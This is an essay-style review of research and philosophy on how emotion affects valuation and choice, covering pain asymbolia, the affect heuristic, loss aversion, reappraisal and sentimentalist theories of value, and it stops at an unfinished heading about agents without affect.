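In 1928, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp objects from blunt ones but hardly reacted when she was pricked, pinched or struck, and never tried to get away. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* reports only about 30 cases of this condition, called pain asymbolia. Six came from a 1988 study by Marcelo Berthier and colleagues, whose patients could identify pain but showed little or no distress. According to *Pain suffering and the self*, they also failed to learn to protect themselves, and five did not react to verbal threats.

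The neurologist Norman Geschwind proposed that damage to the insula cuts the connection between areas that register pain and areas that produce an emotional response. The evidence that the insula is the critical site is weak. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that nobody had replicated Berthier's finding, and that his patients' injuries often extended beyond the insula. The patient it describes still found pain distressing after losing most of his insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides.

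Wherever the damage lies, pain asymbolia suggests that a person can detect an injury, and even call it painful, without feeling any urge to stop it. But the patients are also indifferent to threats, so they may have lost a more general concern for their bodies, not just the unpleasantness of pain. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing whether patients will give up something they want in order to avoid a painless injury, such as permanent damage to a numb finger.

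## Experiments that induce or regulate emotion before a choice

Illness and injury rarely change only a person's emotions, so it is hard to tell how much a patient's loss of emotion affected their choices. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing how healthy people feel, for example by showing them a sad film or asking them to think differently about something upsetting. If randomly assigned groups then choose differently, the film or instruction had an effect, although it may have changed people's thoughts as well as their emotions.

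### Risk as feelings

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to make a parachute jump. On the traditional economic view, she considers how much she would enjoy the jump and how bad an injury would be, and weights each result by its probability. In 2001, the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues argued that this leaves out the fear she feels at the open door of the plane. Her fear is an integral emotion because the decision itself arouses it. Their "risk as feelings" account holds that this fear depends on things like how vivid and close the danger is, and that it can stop her from jumping even if she has calculated that she should.

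People seem to be less sensitive to probability when they choose by feeling than when they calculate. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of a bad outcome. The typical answer rose from $1 at 1% to $18 at 99% when the outcome was losing $20, but only from $7 to $10 when it was a painful electric shock. People seemed to be paying to avoid the thought of a shock, however unlikely it was, even though the shocks were hypothetical.

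### The affect heuristic

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues proposed that people often judge something by their overall good or bad feeling about it, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. Their main evidence is that the more beneficial people think something is, the less risky they tend to think it is, even though dangerous things in the real world tend to have benefits, because people usually ban the ones that don't. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) attributes both judgments to the same feeling, so someone who dislikes pesticides will rate them as both risky and useless.

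In one experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars, beef and air travel. About half of the students had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, which left them less time to analyze. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings for the same item was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. For alcohol, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07. A second comparison, based on each student's ratings across all the items, showed a smaller difference that was only marginally significant.

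In the second experiment, 213 students in Oregon read short texts about the risks or benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. After students read that nuclear power has a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned any benefits. But across the whole experiment, the texts changed individual students' ratings of the attribute they described in the intended direction in only half of cases. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases and in the opposite direction in 23%.

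*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how much people changed their rating of the attribute that the text did not mention.

| What the text said | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Lower benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Higher benefit | +0.74 |
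| The benefit is high | Lower risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Higher risk | −0.14 |

The exception in the last row may mean that reading about a small benefit is too dull to arouse much feeling. People may also know that society seldom tolerates something both useless and dangerous.

The effect is therefore fairly robust, but neither experiment showed that feelings produce it. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. They also mention research in which changing what people could easily recall affected their judgments of risk more than changing their feelings did. To test the affect heuristic properly, researchers would have to change people's feelings about nuclear power without telling them anything about it.

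### Sad stories and sunny days

The effect of an incidental emotion is easier to separate from the effect of information, because the emotion's cause has nothing to do with the decision. In 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people to read a newspaper-style report of a death and then estimate how many people die each year from various causes. Sad stories raised the estimates for every cause. A story about a death from leukemia increased estimates for unrelated dangers about as much as for similar diseases, so readers weren't just drawing conclusions from the facts in the story. A cheerful story lowered the estimates.

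In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people interviewed by telephone were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. The difference disappeared when the interviewer began by asking about the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their current mood as information about their lives, but stop doing so when they notice that it has an irrelevant cause.

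The study became famous, but its sample was small. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless later compared the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans with the weather on the day they answered, and found no consistent effect. This is strong evidence that the weather doesn't much affect how satisfied people say they are with their lives. It is weaker evidence that mood doesn't, because the weather may have little effect on mood.

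### Fear, anger and risk

Johnson and Tversky's result suggests that any bad mood makes the world seem more dangerous. In 2000, the psychologists Lerner and Keltner proposed instead that each emotion makes people appraise new situations as they appraised the one that caused it. Fear goes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, while anger goes with certainty and control. If they are right, a man who is still frightened after a near miss on the road will overestimate the risk of a new investment, and a man who is still angry about it will underestimate that risk, although both feel bad.

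*Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reported that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and risky choices. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. These results held whether the fear or anger was part of a person's temperament or had been induced by the researchers.

The replication by Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, only partly succeeded. They measured the temperaments of 780 Americans, asked them to estimate their chances of experiencing various life events, and gave them a standard test of risk preference. In the test, people choose between saving some victims of a disease for certain and taking a chance on saving all or none. Temperament was related to optimism as predicted, especially about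 good and ambiguous events. It was not related as predicted to optimism about bad events or to the choice in the disease test.

Lu and colleagues also added hope, which is pleasant but uncertain. If appraisals matter more than valence, hope should resemble fear when people think about ambiguous events, but the results didn't support this. The replication left out the original experiment that induced fear and anger, so it tests whether fearful people differ from angry people and can't show how becoming afraid changes a person's choices.

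Other experiments that did induce emotions had different results. *I Feel Therefore I Decide* reports that anger, sadness, fear, physical disgust and moral disgust all made people more willing to take risks than a neutral state did. Fear had a larger effect than anger, the reverse of what Lerner and Keltner's theory predicts. All five emotions also made people less willing to wait for a reward. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022) induced five emotions, including happiness, in 307 students and found that the neutral group scored lowest on a risk-taking questionnaire.

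Whether people are emotional may matter more than which emotion they feel. However, the studies also measured different things. A result about estimates may not apply to choices, because an angry person can think a bet is likely to pay off and still refuse it.

### Disgust, sadness and prices

Incidental emotions may also affect what people will pay. People usually ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, a difference known as the endowment effect. For *Heart strings and purse strings* (2004), Jennifer Lerner, Deborah Small and Loewenstein showed people a disgusting, sad or neutral film clip and then measured how much they valued a set of highlighter pens. Some owned the pens and gave a selling price, while the others chose between the pens and various amounts of cash.

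The researchers expected disgust to make people want to get rid of things and avoid taking in anything new. They expected sadness to make people want to change their circumstances, by letting go of what they had or by getting something else.

| Film clip | Selling price | Price of people who didn't own the pens | Endowment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgusting | Lower | Lower | Disappeared |
| Sad | Lower | Higher | Reversed |

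A general bad mood should have pushed both prices in the same direction after either clip, so this result is better evidence for the influence of specific emotions than the studies of risk provide. But the stakes were a few dollars, and people had just seen the clip. Someone who is sad about a divorce may also want a change, but it doesn't follow that she will sell her house too cheaply.

### A disgusting picture on a good deck

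Priolo, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty*, attached irrelevant disgust to particular options in the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which two of the four decks lose money overall. One group of the 134 participants saw a disgusting picture whenever they chose a card from a good deck, a second group saw one whenever they chose from a bad deck, and a third saw no pictures.

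The picture made people less likely to choose the good decks, but only for the first 20 of the 100 cards. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical player began with about a 37% chance of choosing a good deck if those decks came with the picture and about 44% if there was no picture, a difference of one or two cards in the first 20. After that, both groups chose the good decks equally often. Players may have learned to ignore their disgust as they found out what the decks paid, or they may have got used to the picture.

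The picture affected players' choices when it came with the good decks, but it did not help them avoid the bad ones. The researchers had found the same asymmetry with an unpleasant sound. They suggest that players dismiss a feeling they recognize as irrelevant, but this doesn't explain why players failed to dismiss it when it came with the good decks. In an experiment by Andre Pittig and colleagues, people with a phobia of spiders avoided any deck that came with a picture of a spider, good or bad. Perhaps strong fear is harder to dismiss than mild disgust.

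In the same study, players in all three groups learned to prefer the good decks, but their skin conductance and heart rate before a choice did not differ between good and bad decks. This adds to the evidence that people can learn the game without the bodily warnings described in Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, although faulty equipment and noisy data left only 94 players in the skin conductance analysis.

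### Changing an emotion before it changes a choice

The psychologist James Gross distinguished five points at which people can regulate an emotion. *The Electrocortical Effects of Repurposing and Reconstrual on the Regulation of Disgust* lists them. The examples here describe an investor who panics when share prices fall.

| Point of regulation | What the investor might do |
|---|---|
| Choosing the situation | Stay away from financial news |
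| Changing the situation | Arrange for a friend to approve any sale |
| Directing attention | Look at the ten-year chart instead of today's losses |
| Changing the interpretation | Tell himself that shares are now cheaper to buy |
| Changing the response | Keep a calm face while still feeling panic |

Reappraisal, which means reinterpreting a situation, acts before an emotion is fully under way, while suppression hides an emotion that has already started. *A new understanding of the cognitive reappraisal technique* describes suppression as leaving the feeling unchanged and sometimes increasing arousal. Suppression may be more effective than that. In the experiment in *The influence of emotion regulation on convergent thinking under different cognitive loads*, both strategies made people feel better than viewing the material freely did, and reappraisal helped more.

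Reappraising an emotional reaction has a modest effect, averaging 0.36 standard deviations in a meta-analysis cited in *Shades of Rage*. If reactions follow a bell curve, the average person who reappraises reacts less strongly than about 64% of people who don't. Researchers disagree about how much effort reappraisal takes. It seems to need little sustained effort in healthy people, but people with brain injuries who have poor working memory take longer to think of a new interpretation.

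In the largest test, Ke Wang and colleagues (2021) showed photographs about the COVID-19 pandemic to more than 20,000 people in 87 countries and regions. Some learned to reinterpret the situation, for example by remembering that scientists were studying the disease. Others learned to look for something good that might come of it. Both kinds of reappraisal reduced negative emotions and increased positive ones compared with control groups.

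People who reappraised also remained as willing as the others to take precautions against the virus. If fear were the main reason people intended to wash their hands or stay at home, calming them should have weakened those intentions. But their fear may not have fallen enough to have this effect, and people don't always do what they intend.

### Thinking like a trader

Peter Sokol-Hessner and colleagues tested whether reappraisal changes actual choices in *Thinking like a trader selectively reduces individuals' loss aversion*. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018), in *The Psychological and Neural Basis of Loss Aversion*, give the usual formula:

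utility of winning x dollars = x^ρ

utility of losing x dollars = −λ × x^ρ

Here λ measures loss aversion. If it is 2, a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, and if it is 1, they count equally. The exponent ρ describes how quickly the utility of each extra dollar shrinks. With λ at 2 and ρ at 0.8, winning $5 has a utility of 3.6 and losing $5 has a utility of −7.2.

The average λ among the experiment's 30 participants was 1.4. Suppose a woman with this λ, and a ρ of 0.8, can toss a coin to win $10 or lose $7. Winning $10 has a utility of about 6.31, and losing $7 has a utility of about −6.64 (−1.4 × 4.74). The average of the two is about −0.2, so she refuses the bet, although it would earn her $1.50 on average. If her λ fell to 1.3, the average utility would rise to about +0.1 and she would accept.

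Participants made a series of such choices for real money. In some choices, they treated each bet as if it were the only one. In others, they imagined being professional traders and thought of each bet as part of a portfolio. Thinking like a trader reduced both their loss aversion and their sweating in response to losses. People who were more loss averse also tended to have a larger difference between their arousal at losses and at gains. *Thinking Like A Trader* (2019), a summary of this line of research, adds that the strategy reduced brain activity associated with loss aversion.

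These findings fit the idea that people avoid losses because of how bad they feel, and take more risks when losses feel less bad. But thinking about a portfolio also changes how people reason about the bets. Tossing the coin once carries a 50% chance of losing money, while tossing it 100 times for the same stakes carries only about a 4% chance of ending up behind. A person who understands this could accept more bets for that reason, and then sweat less because each loss matters less to her. The researchers also measured sweating after the outcome, so it can't have caused the choice.

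Studies of drugs and brain damage offer evidence that doesn't depend on instructions. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge report that propranolol, which blocks the action of noradrenaline, reduced loss aversion in some people without changing their general attitude to risk. Two patients with damage to the amygdala showed no loss aversion. The dopamine drug levodopa made people more willing to gamble for gains but did not affect loss aversion.

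People expect a loss to affect them more than an equal gain, but in experiments their happiness after the outcome wasn't related to how loss averse they had been. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge conclude that people are more sensitive to losses than to gains mainly while they anticipate an outcome and just as they experience it. If so, some people turn down good bets to avoid a disappointment that would quickly pass.

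Reducing loss aversion doesn't always help. An investor with less of it may earn more, but someone with barely enough food has good reason to fear a loss. *Why Do We Take Risks?* describes studies suggesting that people who habitually reappraise take greater risks because they are less sensitive to the size and likelihood of a loss, although the evidence is mixed. A gambler may also think like a trader to discount his losses, telling himself that they are part of a long series.

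### Self-control as a change in value

People often describe self-control as a fight between reason and feeling. On this view, a dieter first values a slice of cake for its taste and then has to overrule that value by reasoning. She could also control herself by giving more weight to health when she first values the cake, so that she wants it less overall.

A simple sum shows how this could work:

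value = taste + w × health

A slice of cake might score 2 for taste and −2 for health, while an apple scores 1 for both. If health has no weight (w = 0), the cake is worth 2 and the apple 1. If health counts as much as taste (w = 1), the cake is worth 0 and the apple 2, so the dieter can choose the apple without overriding a preference for the cake.

In 2009, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned the brains of 37 dieters who rated foods for taste and health, then chose which to eat. Some dieters often refused tasty but unhealthy foods, while others mostly chose by taste. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) tracked the value of the food to the dieter, as inferred from their choices. This activity reflected both taste and health in the dieters with good self-control, but only taste in the others. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active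 when people exercised self-control, and the researchers argued that it supports self-control by influencing the vmPFC.

The result suggests that the value itself changed. If another area had simply blocked the choice, the vmPFC would have continued to follow taste alone. But the researchers did not create the difference in how the groups chose. Hare and colleagues later asked people to pay attention to the healthiness of food. This made their choices healthier and made vmPFC activity depend more on health, so attention can explain at least part of the difference.

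Neither experiment shows that the successful dieters felt less tempted, since taste ratings do not measure craving and vmPFC activity does not necessarily reflect feeling. Deliberation can work by changing how much an option is worth to someone, but whether this requires a change in feeling is unclear. The trader experiment does not settle the question either, because the participants changed both their choices and their emotional responses.

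### From the laboratory to large decisions

Laboratory inductions can show that a feeling alters a choice, but they are a poor guide to how much feelings alter the choices people care most about, because researchers can't ethically terrify volunteers or make them grieve. Clips that arouse one emotion unusually well may also exaggerate the effect. Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2024) tested this in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?* by comparing material aimed at a single emotion with more natural material that aroused a mixture. Both affected how much people valued lottery tickets, and the natural material had the stronger effect.

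An incidental emotion is more dangerous when a large decision has to be made quickly, as when an employer wants an answer by the evening. A couple who spend three months deciding whether to emigrate will be cheerful on some days and gloomy on others, so one sad film should have little influence on their decision. *Neurophysiological markers of emotion regulation predict efficacy of entrepreneurship education* lists waiting, reappraisal, suppression and arousing a second emotion among the ways to reduce the influence of emotion. Waiting works less well against integral emotions, such as the couple's fear of leaving their friends, which will return whenever they think about the move.

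Field studies cover stronger emotions and more serious consequences than these experiments, but they usually can't show what causes what. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* (Fisher-Fox, Prestigiacomo and Cyders, 2024) reviews evidence that people who tend to act rashly when upset or elated also drink and gamble more heavily. This makes it plausible that intense emotion leads to bad decisions, but drinking and gambling also cause intense emotions.

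Research on professional traders comes closer to testing how emotion affects large decisions. *Real-time extended psychophysiological analysis of financial risk processing* recorded traders' bodily responses during normal work and found that arousal changed with the market and with their own transactions. *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making* describes research in which traders who regulated their emotions early performed better, while regulating them late did not help. Good traders may be calm because they regulate their emotions well, or because they are making money. Researchers could test this by teaching reappraisal to a randomly chosen half of a firm's new traders and comparing the two groups' results a year later.

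## Philosophical arguments that value depends on emotion

Experiments show that feelings can change how much people value an option. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that value itself, or judgments about value, depend on emotion. This family of views is called sentimentalism, though many sentimentalists use "sentiment" to cover desires as well as emotions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) introduces this family of views with a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal. A French handyman, J., spent a whole day installing a skylight for a neighbor he barely knew. The work would normally have cost over 600 euros, but J. asked for nothing, and the neighbor and his wife ate lunch without offering him any. A few days later, the neighbor suggested that he and J. take a scuba diving course together. J. said he would love to but couldn't afford the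 150 euros, so the neighbor went alone.

Most people who hear this feel something like anger at the neighbor and also think he behaved badly. Sentimentalists make at least four claims about how the feeling and the judgment are connected.

| Claim | In J.'s case | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions cause value judgments | Anger leads people to think the neighbor behaved badly | Hume, Smith |
| Value judgments express or consist in emotions | Thinking that he behaved badly is a way of disapproving of him | Ayer, Stevenson, Gibbard |
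| Emotions let people perceive value | Anger reveals the offense, much as sight reveals a color | Tappolet |
| Value is what merits an emotion | His behavior was outrageous if outrage at it is fitting | Brentano, McDowell, Wiggins, D'Arms and Jacobson |

A philosopher can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. Sabine Roeser, for example, thinks that emotions reveal moral facts that do not depend on anyone's emotions.

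### Hume's argument about motivation

The most influential argument for sentimentalism starts from what moves people to act. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning can establish only relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and facts about the world, such as what causes what.
2. Neither kind of knowledge moves people to act unless they already care about something it bears on.
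3. So reason alone never moves anyone to act.
4. Only something that can move a person to act can oppose a passion.
5. So reason alone can't oppose a passion either.

Hume concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions". He gave the example of a merchant who adds up his accounts. The arithmetic affects what the merchant does only because he wants to pay his debts. If a man wants a fruit because he wrongly thinks it is delicious, reasoning can correct his belief. But according to Hume, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch his finger has made no mistake in reasoning.

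Hume extended his argument from motivation to morality by adding the premise that moral judgments move people to act. If they do, and reason alone can't, then moral judgments must come at least partly from something other than reason. Kauppinen, in *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*, quotes a related argument from Hume. A man exercises for his health, wants health so that he can work, works for money and wants money for pleasure. These reasons have to end in something he wants for its own sake, and Hume thought that only human feeling could supply it.

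Kantian philosophers reply that reason can motivate by itself. Suppose a woman of 30 pays into a pension, although she feels nothing when she thinks about retirement. A follower of Hume will say that she must have a present desire to be comfortable when she is old. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepted that people who act this way have such desires, but argued that the desire may come from recognizing a reason. The woman may want to save because she sees that her needs at 70 will be as real as her needs now.

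Hume's defenders can answer that some people see just as clearly that they have a reason to save, yet save nothing. Christine Korsgaard argued in 1986 that such failures prove little, because people also fail to act on reasoning about means, which Hume accepted. A man may want to keep his teeth, know that he needs a dentist, and still not go. His desire will move him to go only if he is also rational. If reasoning about means can motivate rational people even though it sometimes fails, reasoning about goals might do the same. Korsgaard thought the real question was whether reasoning can show that a goal is worth having, which Hume assumed to be impossible.

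Her reply weakens the second premise but doesn't refute it, because Kantians still need an example of reasoning that would give a goal to someone who cared about nothing. Evidence from patients doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a man with basal ganglia damage says that his daughter's happiness matters but never calls her. He may have lost a passion, as Hume would say, or the damage may prevent his reason from having its normal effect.

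Even if Hume was right, his argument doesn't show that people need to feel anything in order to value something. He thought that many motives, including benevolence and the love of life, are "calm passions", which are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling". People mistake them for reason because they are barely felt. The argument therefore supports the claim that valuing requires desires, or something that works like them, and a state with functional valence might be enough.

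### Does feeling cause moral judgment?

Hume and Adam Smith explained moral judgment through sympathy, by which they meant sharing other people's feelings. On Smith's account, observers imagine being J., feel resentment on his behalf, and condemn the neighbor if an impartial and well-informed spectator would share that resentment. Both men knew that sympathy is biased toward friends and family. Hume thought people correct for this because they would otherwise contradict each other constantly.

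In a modern version of this view, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that a quick feeling usually causes a moral judgment, and that reasoning mostly justifies it afterwards. To test this, researchers have tried to make people's moral judgments harsher by disgusting them with something irrelevant, such as a bad smell. Disgust is useful for this test because, unlike anger, it can occur without thinking that someone has done wrong.

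In 2011, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and the philosopher Jesse Prinz reported, from a study of 57 people, that a bitter drink made moral judgments harsher. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues repeated the study in 2020 with 1,137 people in 11 samples and found no reliable effect. Landy and Goodwin had already pooled 50 published and unpublished experiments in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015) and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. If judgments follow a bell curve, the average disgusted person was harsher than only about 54% of people who weren't made to feel disgusted. When they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect fell to −0.01.

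A newer meta-analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations in 101 studies. This seems to conflict with Landy and Goodwin's result, but the two aren't directly comparable because 49 of the studies were correlational and the researchers did not include unpublished work. People who are easily disgusted do tend to judge others' actions more harshly. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in moral judgment.

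The link between disgust and moral judgment may have little to do with disgust in particular. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgments, and that disgust sensitivity predicts nonmoral judgments too. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), people with a hand in ice water judged offenses more severely than people with a hand in imitation vomit.

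These results count against the idea that any passing disgust makes people moralistic. They are weaker evidence against Hume and Smith, who were interested in feelings about the act itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry argues that sentimentalists can easily explain why people condemn the kinds of acts that upset them anyway, and that for rationalists this is a coincidence. Rationalists can answer that anger and reasoning both respond to the harm an act does. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to weaken people's feelings about an act without changing their beliefs about it.

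### Psychopathy and autism

Psychopaths seem to offer a natural test of whether moral judgment depends on emotion, because they feel little guilt or concern for others. Shaun Nichols argues that people regard a rule as moral rather than conventional when it forbids something that would upset them even without the rule. For example, most children say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would not. Nichols cites evidence that psychopaths fail to make this distinction even though they can reason normally.

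The evidence that psychopaths fail to distinguish moral from conventional rules is less clear than it first appeared. In James Blair's 1995 study, psychopathic offenders treated the two alike, but they said that breaking either kind of rule would be wrong even if the authorities allowed it. Blair suspected that they wanted to look reformed. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed this incentive by telling offenders how many acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well offenders identified those acts, although some individual traits did. Heidi Maibom and Joshua May add that psychopaths also have problems with reasoning, which could explain any difficulty they have with moral judgment.

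In 2002, Jeanette Kennett used autism to argue for the Kantian side. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are feeling, yet care a great deal about treating them rightly, and some work out by explicit reasoning what other people need. Psychopaths can be good at reading others without caring how they treat them. Kennett concluded that being moral depends more on a concern for reasons than on empathy.

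Her argument works against theories that make empathy essential, but not against sentimentalism in general. People who have difficulty reading distress can still care about it, and many autistic people are upset when they learn that they have hurt someone. Victoria McGeer also replied that a concern for reasons may itself be emotional, for example if it comes from a passion for order. Neither group lacks affect altogether. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also retain some affect, and their unusual moral choices are open to similar disputes.

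### Judgments as expressions of feeling

A. J. Ayer claimed in 1936 that calling a theft wrong adds nothing to the description of it. In his view, the speaker only expresses disapproval, as she might by mentioning the theft in a tone of horror. Expressing a feeling is different from reporting one. If Ann said that eating people is wrong and Beth, a cannibal, said that it isn't, and each were only reporting her own feelings, both could be right and they would not disagree. Charles Stevenson argued that they do disagree, in attitude, because they want things that can't both happen.

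Logic is a harder problem for this view. Someone can accept that if stealing is wrong, then paying a child to steal is wrong, without disapproving of either. The word "wrong" doesn't express disapproval in that sentence, but it must mean the same thing there as in "stealing is wrong" for the two sentences to imply that paying a child to steal is wrong. Philosophers have proposed many solutions, and all are controversial.

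People also make moral judgments without any noticeable feeling, as when an auditor on her fortieth case of the week judges that a fraud was wrong. Allan Gibbard allows for this by connecting moral judgment to emotion indirectly. On his account, to think an act wrong is to think that it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent it. The auditor can think this without feeling resentment herself. Nichols replies instead that she is applying a rule that people first accepted because of their feelings. Smith had said much the same about most everyday moral judgments.

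Both replies are plausible, but they make the theory less ambitious. If a rule can work without the feeling that led people to accept it, emotion may help explain how a judgment arose without being part of it.

### Emotions as perceptions of value

Christine Tappolet compares emotions to perceptions. On her view, being afraid of a dog gives a person some justification for believing it is dangerous, just as seeing a dog gives some justification for believing it is there. Adam Pelser adds that someone who can't feel awe could learn from others that a mountain range is sublime, but would know it only by hearsay, like a color-blind person who has been told that a tomato is red.

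Comparing emotions to perceptions makes sense of recalcitrant emotions, which persist when a person's judgment contradicts them. Many people who are terrified of flying know that it is safer than driving. If fear were a judgment of danger, they would have to believe that the flight is both dangerous and safe. If fear is more like a perception, there is no contradiction, just as there is none when a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people call a fear of flying irrational, while nobody is irrational for seeing the stick as bent.

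Michael Brady raises a related objection. It is reasonable to ask someone why she is afraid of a dog, but we don't ask why she sees one. If someone asks why she thinks a bridge is dangerous, "because I'm afraid of it" is a poor answer. Robert Cowan replies that emotions get their facts from other beliefs and perceptions but can still add justification for an evaluation. J.'s friends must know what the neighbor did before they can be angry about it, and their anger may then help them see it as an offense.

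A harder objection to answer is that emotions also depend on what people already care about. A broken vase makes its owner sad only if she wanted to keep it. Appraisal theories also imply this dependence, since they explain emotions by goals that a person already has. When a desire affects what people see, it usually makes the perception less trustworthy, as when a prospector who badly wants to find gold mistakes a rock for it. A defender of the perceptual theory can say that some concerns are justified and others aren't, but then needs a way to justify concerns without relying on emotion.

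### Value as what merits an emotion

A joke can be funny even if a tired audience doesn't laugh, so being funny can't simply mean causing amusement. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson hold that a joke is funny if amusement is a fitting response to it. In *The Strike of the Demon*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004) trace the general idea to Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1889 that a thing is good when it is correct to love it. John McDowell holds that a valuable object has to merit the right response, whereas a red object only has to cause the right experience. Everyone could therefore be wrong about what is valuable, since slavery would not merit approval even if people came to approve of it.

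Whether an emotion is fitting is a different question from whether it is morally right to feel it. D'Arms and Jacobson think that a cruel joke may be funny even though it is wrong to laugh at it. They call it the "moralistic fallacy" to infer that an emotion is unfitting because it would be wrong to feel it.

One objection is that the theory is circular. It explains the shameful as what merits shame, but if shame is the pain of thinking that one has done something shameful, the explanation uses the word it was meant to explain. David Wiggins accepts the circularity and thinks that learning how shame and the shameful are related can still be informative. D'Arms and Jacobson try to avoid it by identifying emotions by their goals and action tendencies, so that fear is a state whose urgent goal is to avoid a threat. Olson (2023), reviewing their book *Rational Sentimentalism*, notes that they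 admit this is hard for joy and sorrow.

Another objection concerns reasons of the wrong kind. Suppose a demon will kill you unless you admire him. You have an excellent reason to admire him, but he is not admirable. Conversely, if a rich and generous friend might stop giving you presents when he notices your envy, you have a good reason not to envy him, but his possessions are no less enviable.

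Some philosophers answer that the threat is a reason to try to admire the demon, not a reason to admire him. Others think that only facts about the object should count, not the benefits of the attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* points out that this doesn't work, because it is also a fact about the demon that he will kill you unless you admire him. McHugh and Way, in *Fittingness First*, avoid the problem by treating fittingness as basic instead of explaining it by reasons. The demon's threat then makes admiration useful but not fitting.

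Their solution gives the right answer about the demon but leaves open what makes an emotion fitting. D'Arms and Jacobson defend anger partly on the grounds that it reflects a widespread human concern that is very hard to remove. Olson objects that the same may be true of hostility to strangers. D'Arms and Jacobson can say that critical reflection undermines that hostility, but Olson asks why it could not also undermine the desire for revenge.

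The theory also gives actual feelings a smaller role than its name might suggest. Krister Bykvist imagines a world that contains happy egrets but nobody who could value their happiness. Their happiness seems good, and a defender of the theory can agree by saying that people in our world would be right to be glad about it. So something could have value in a world where nobody feels any emotion about it. The fitting response need not be an emotion either, since A. C. Ewing, who developed the theory in the 1940s, also counted choice and pursuit as fitting responses.

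### What it is to value something

What makes something valuable is a different question from what it takes for a person to value it. Scheffler ties valuing to a lasting disposition to feel emotions, and Niko Kolodny gave a similar account of love in 2003. A father who values his relationship with his daughter worries when she is late, and believes that being her father gives him reason to worry. Someone who frets about a soap opera character but sees no reason to do so has the emotion but not the belief. Because the disposition lasts, the father still values the relationship when he is asleep or busy.

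Other accounts don't mention emotion. The simplest is that to value something is to want it, but Gary Watson objected in 1975 that people have desires they place no value on, such as a losing squash player's urge to hit his opponent with the racket. David Lewis suggested in 1989 that valuing something is wanting to want it, which would exclude the squash player's urge because he presumably wishes he didn't have it. Watson tied valuing to judgments about what is good. Similarly, T. M. Scanlon held that people value something when they think they have reasons for certain positive attitudes and actions toward it. These judgment-based accounts have trouble with a reader who admits that the Icelandic sagas are worth admiring but has no interest in them, and so doesn't seem to value them.

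Michael Bratman's account of valuing is the most useful for a being without emotions. He proposes that people value something when they have a policy of giving it weight in their decisions. A woman may judge that medicine and music are equally worthwhile and then commit herself to music. Her policy, rather than her judgment, explains why she turns down a place at medical school. On this account, a guardian who puts a child's welfare first for twenty years values it, even if she never feels anything about it.

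A critic can reply that an executor also has a policy of following a dead stranger's wishes, but doesn't value what the stranger valued. Bratman could answer that the executor's policy ends with the job, whereas the guardian's shapes her whole life. But if the child died, a parent would grieve, while the guardian would have one policy fewer to follow, and many people would conclude that she had never really valued the child. The same test is less convincing for principles. If a woman tells the truth for forty years even though it badly damages her career, it seems odd to deny that she values honesty just because lies don't upset her.

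## Whether an agent without affect could hold stable values

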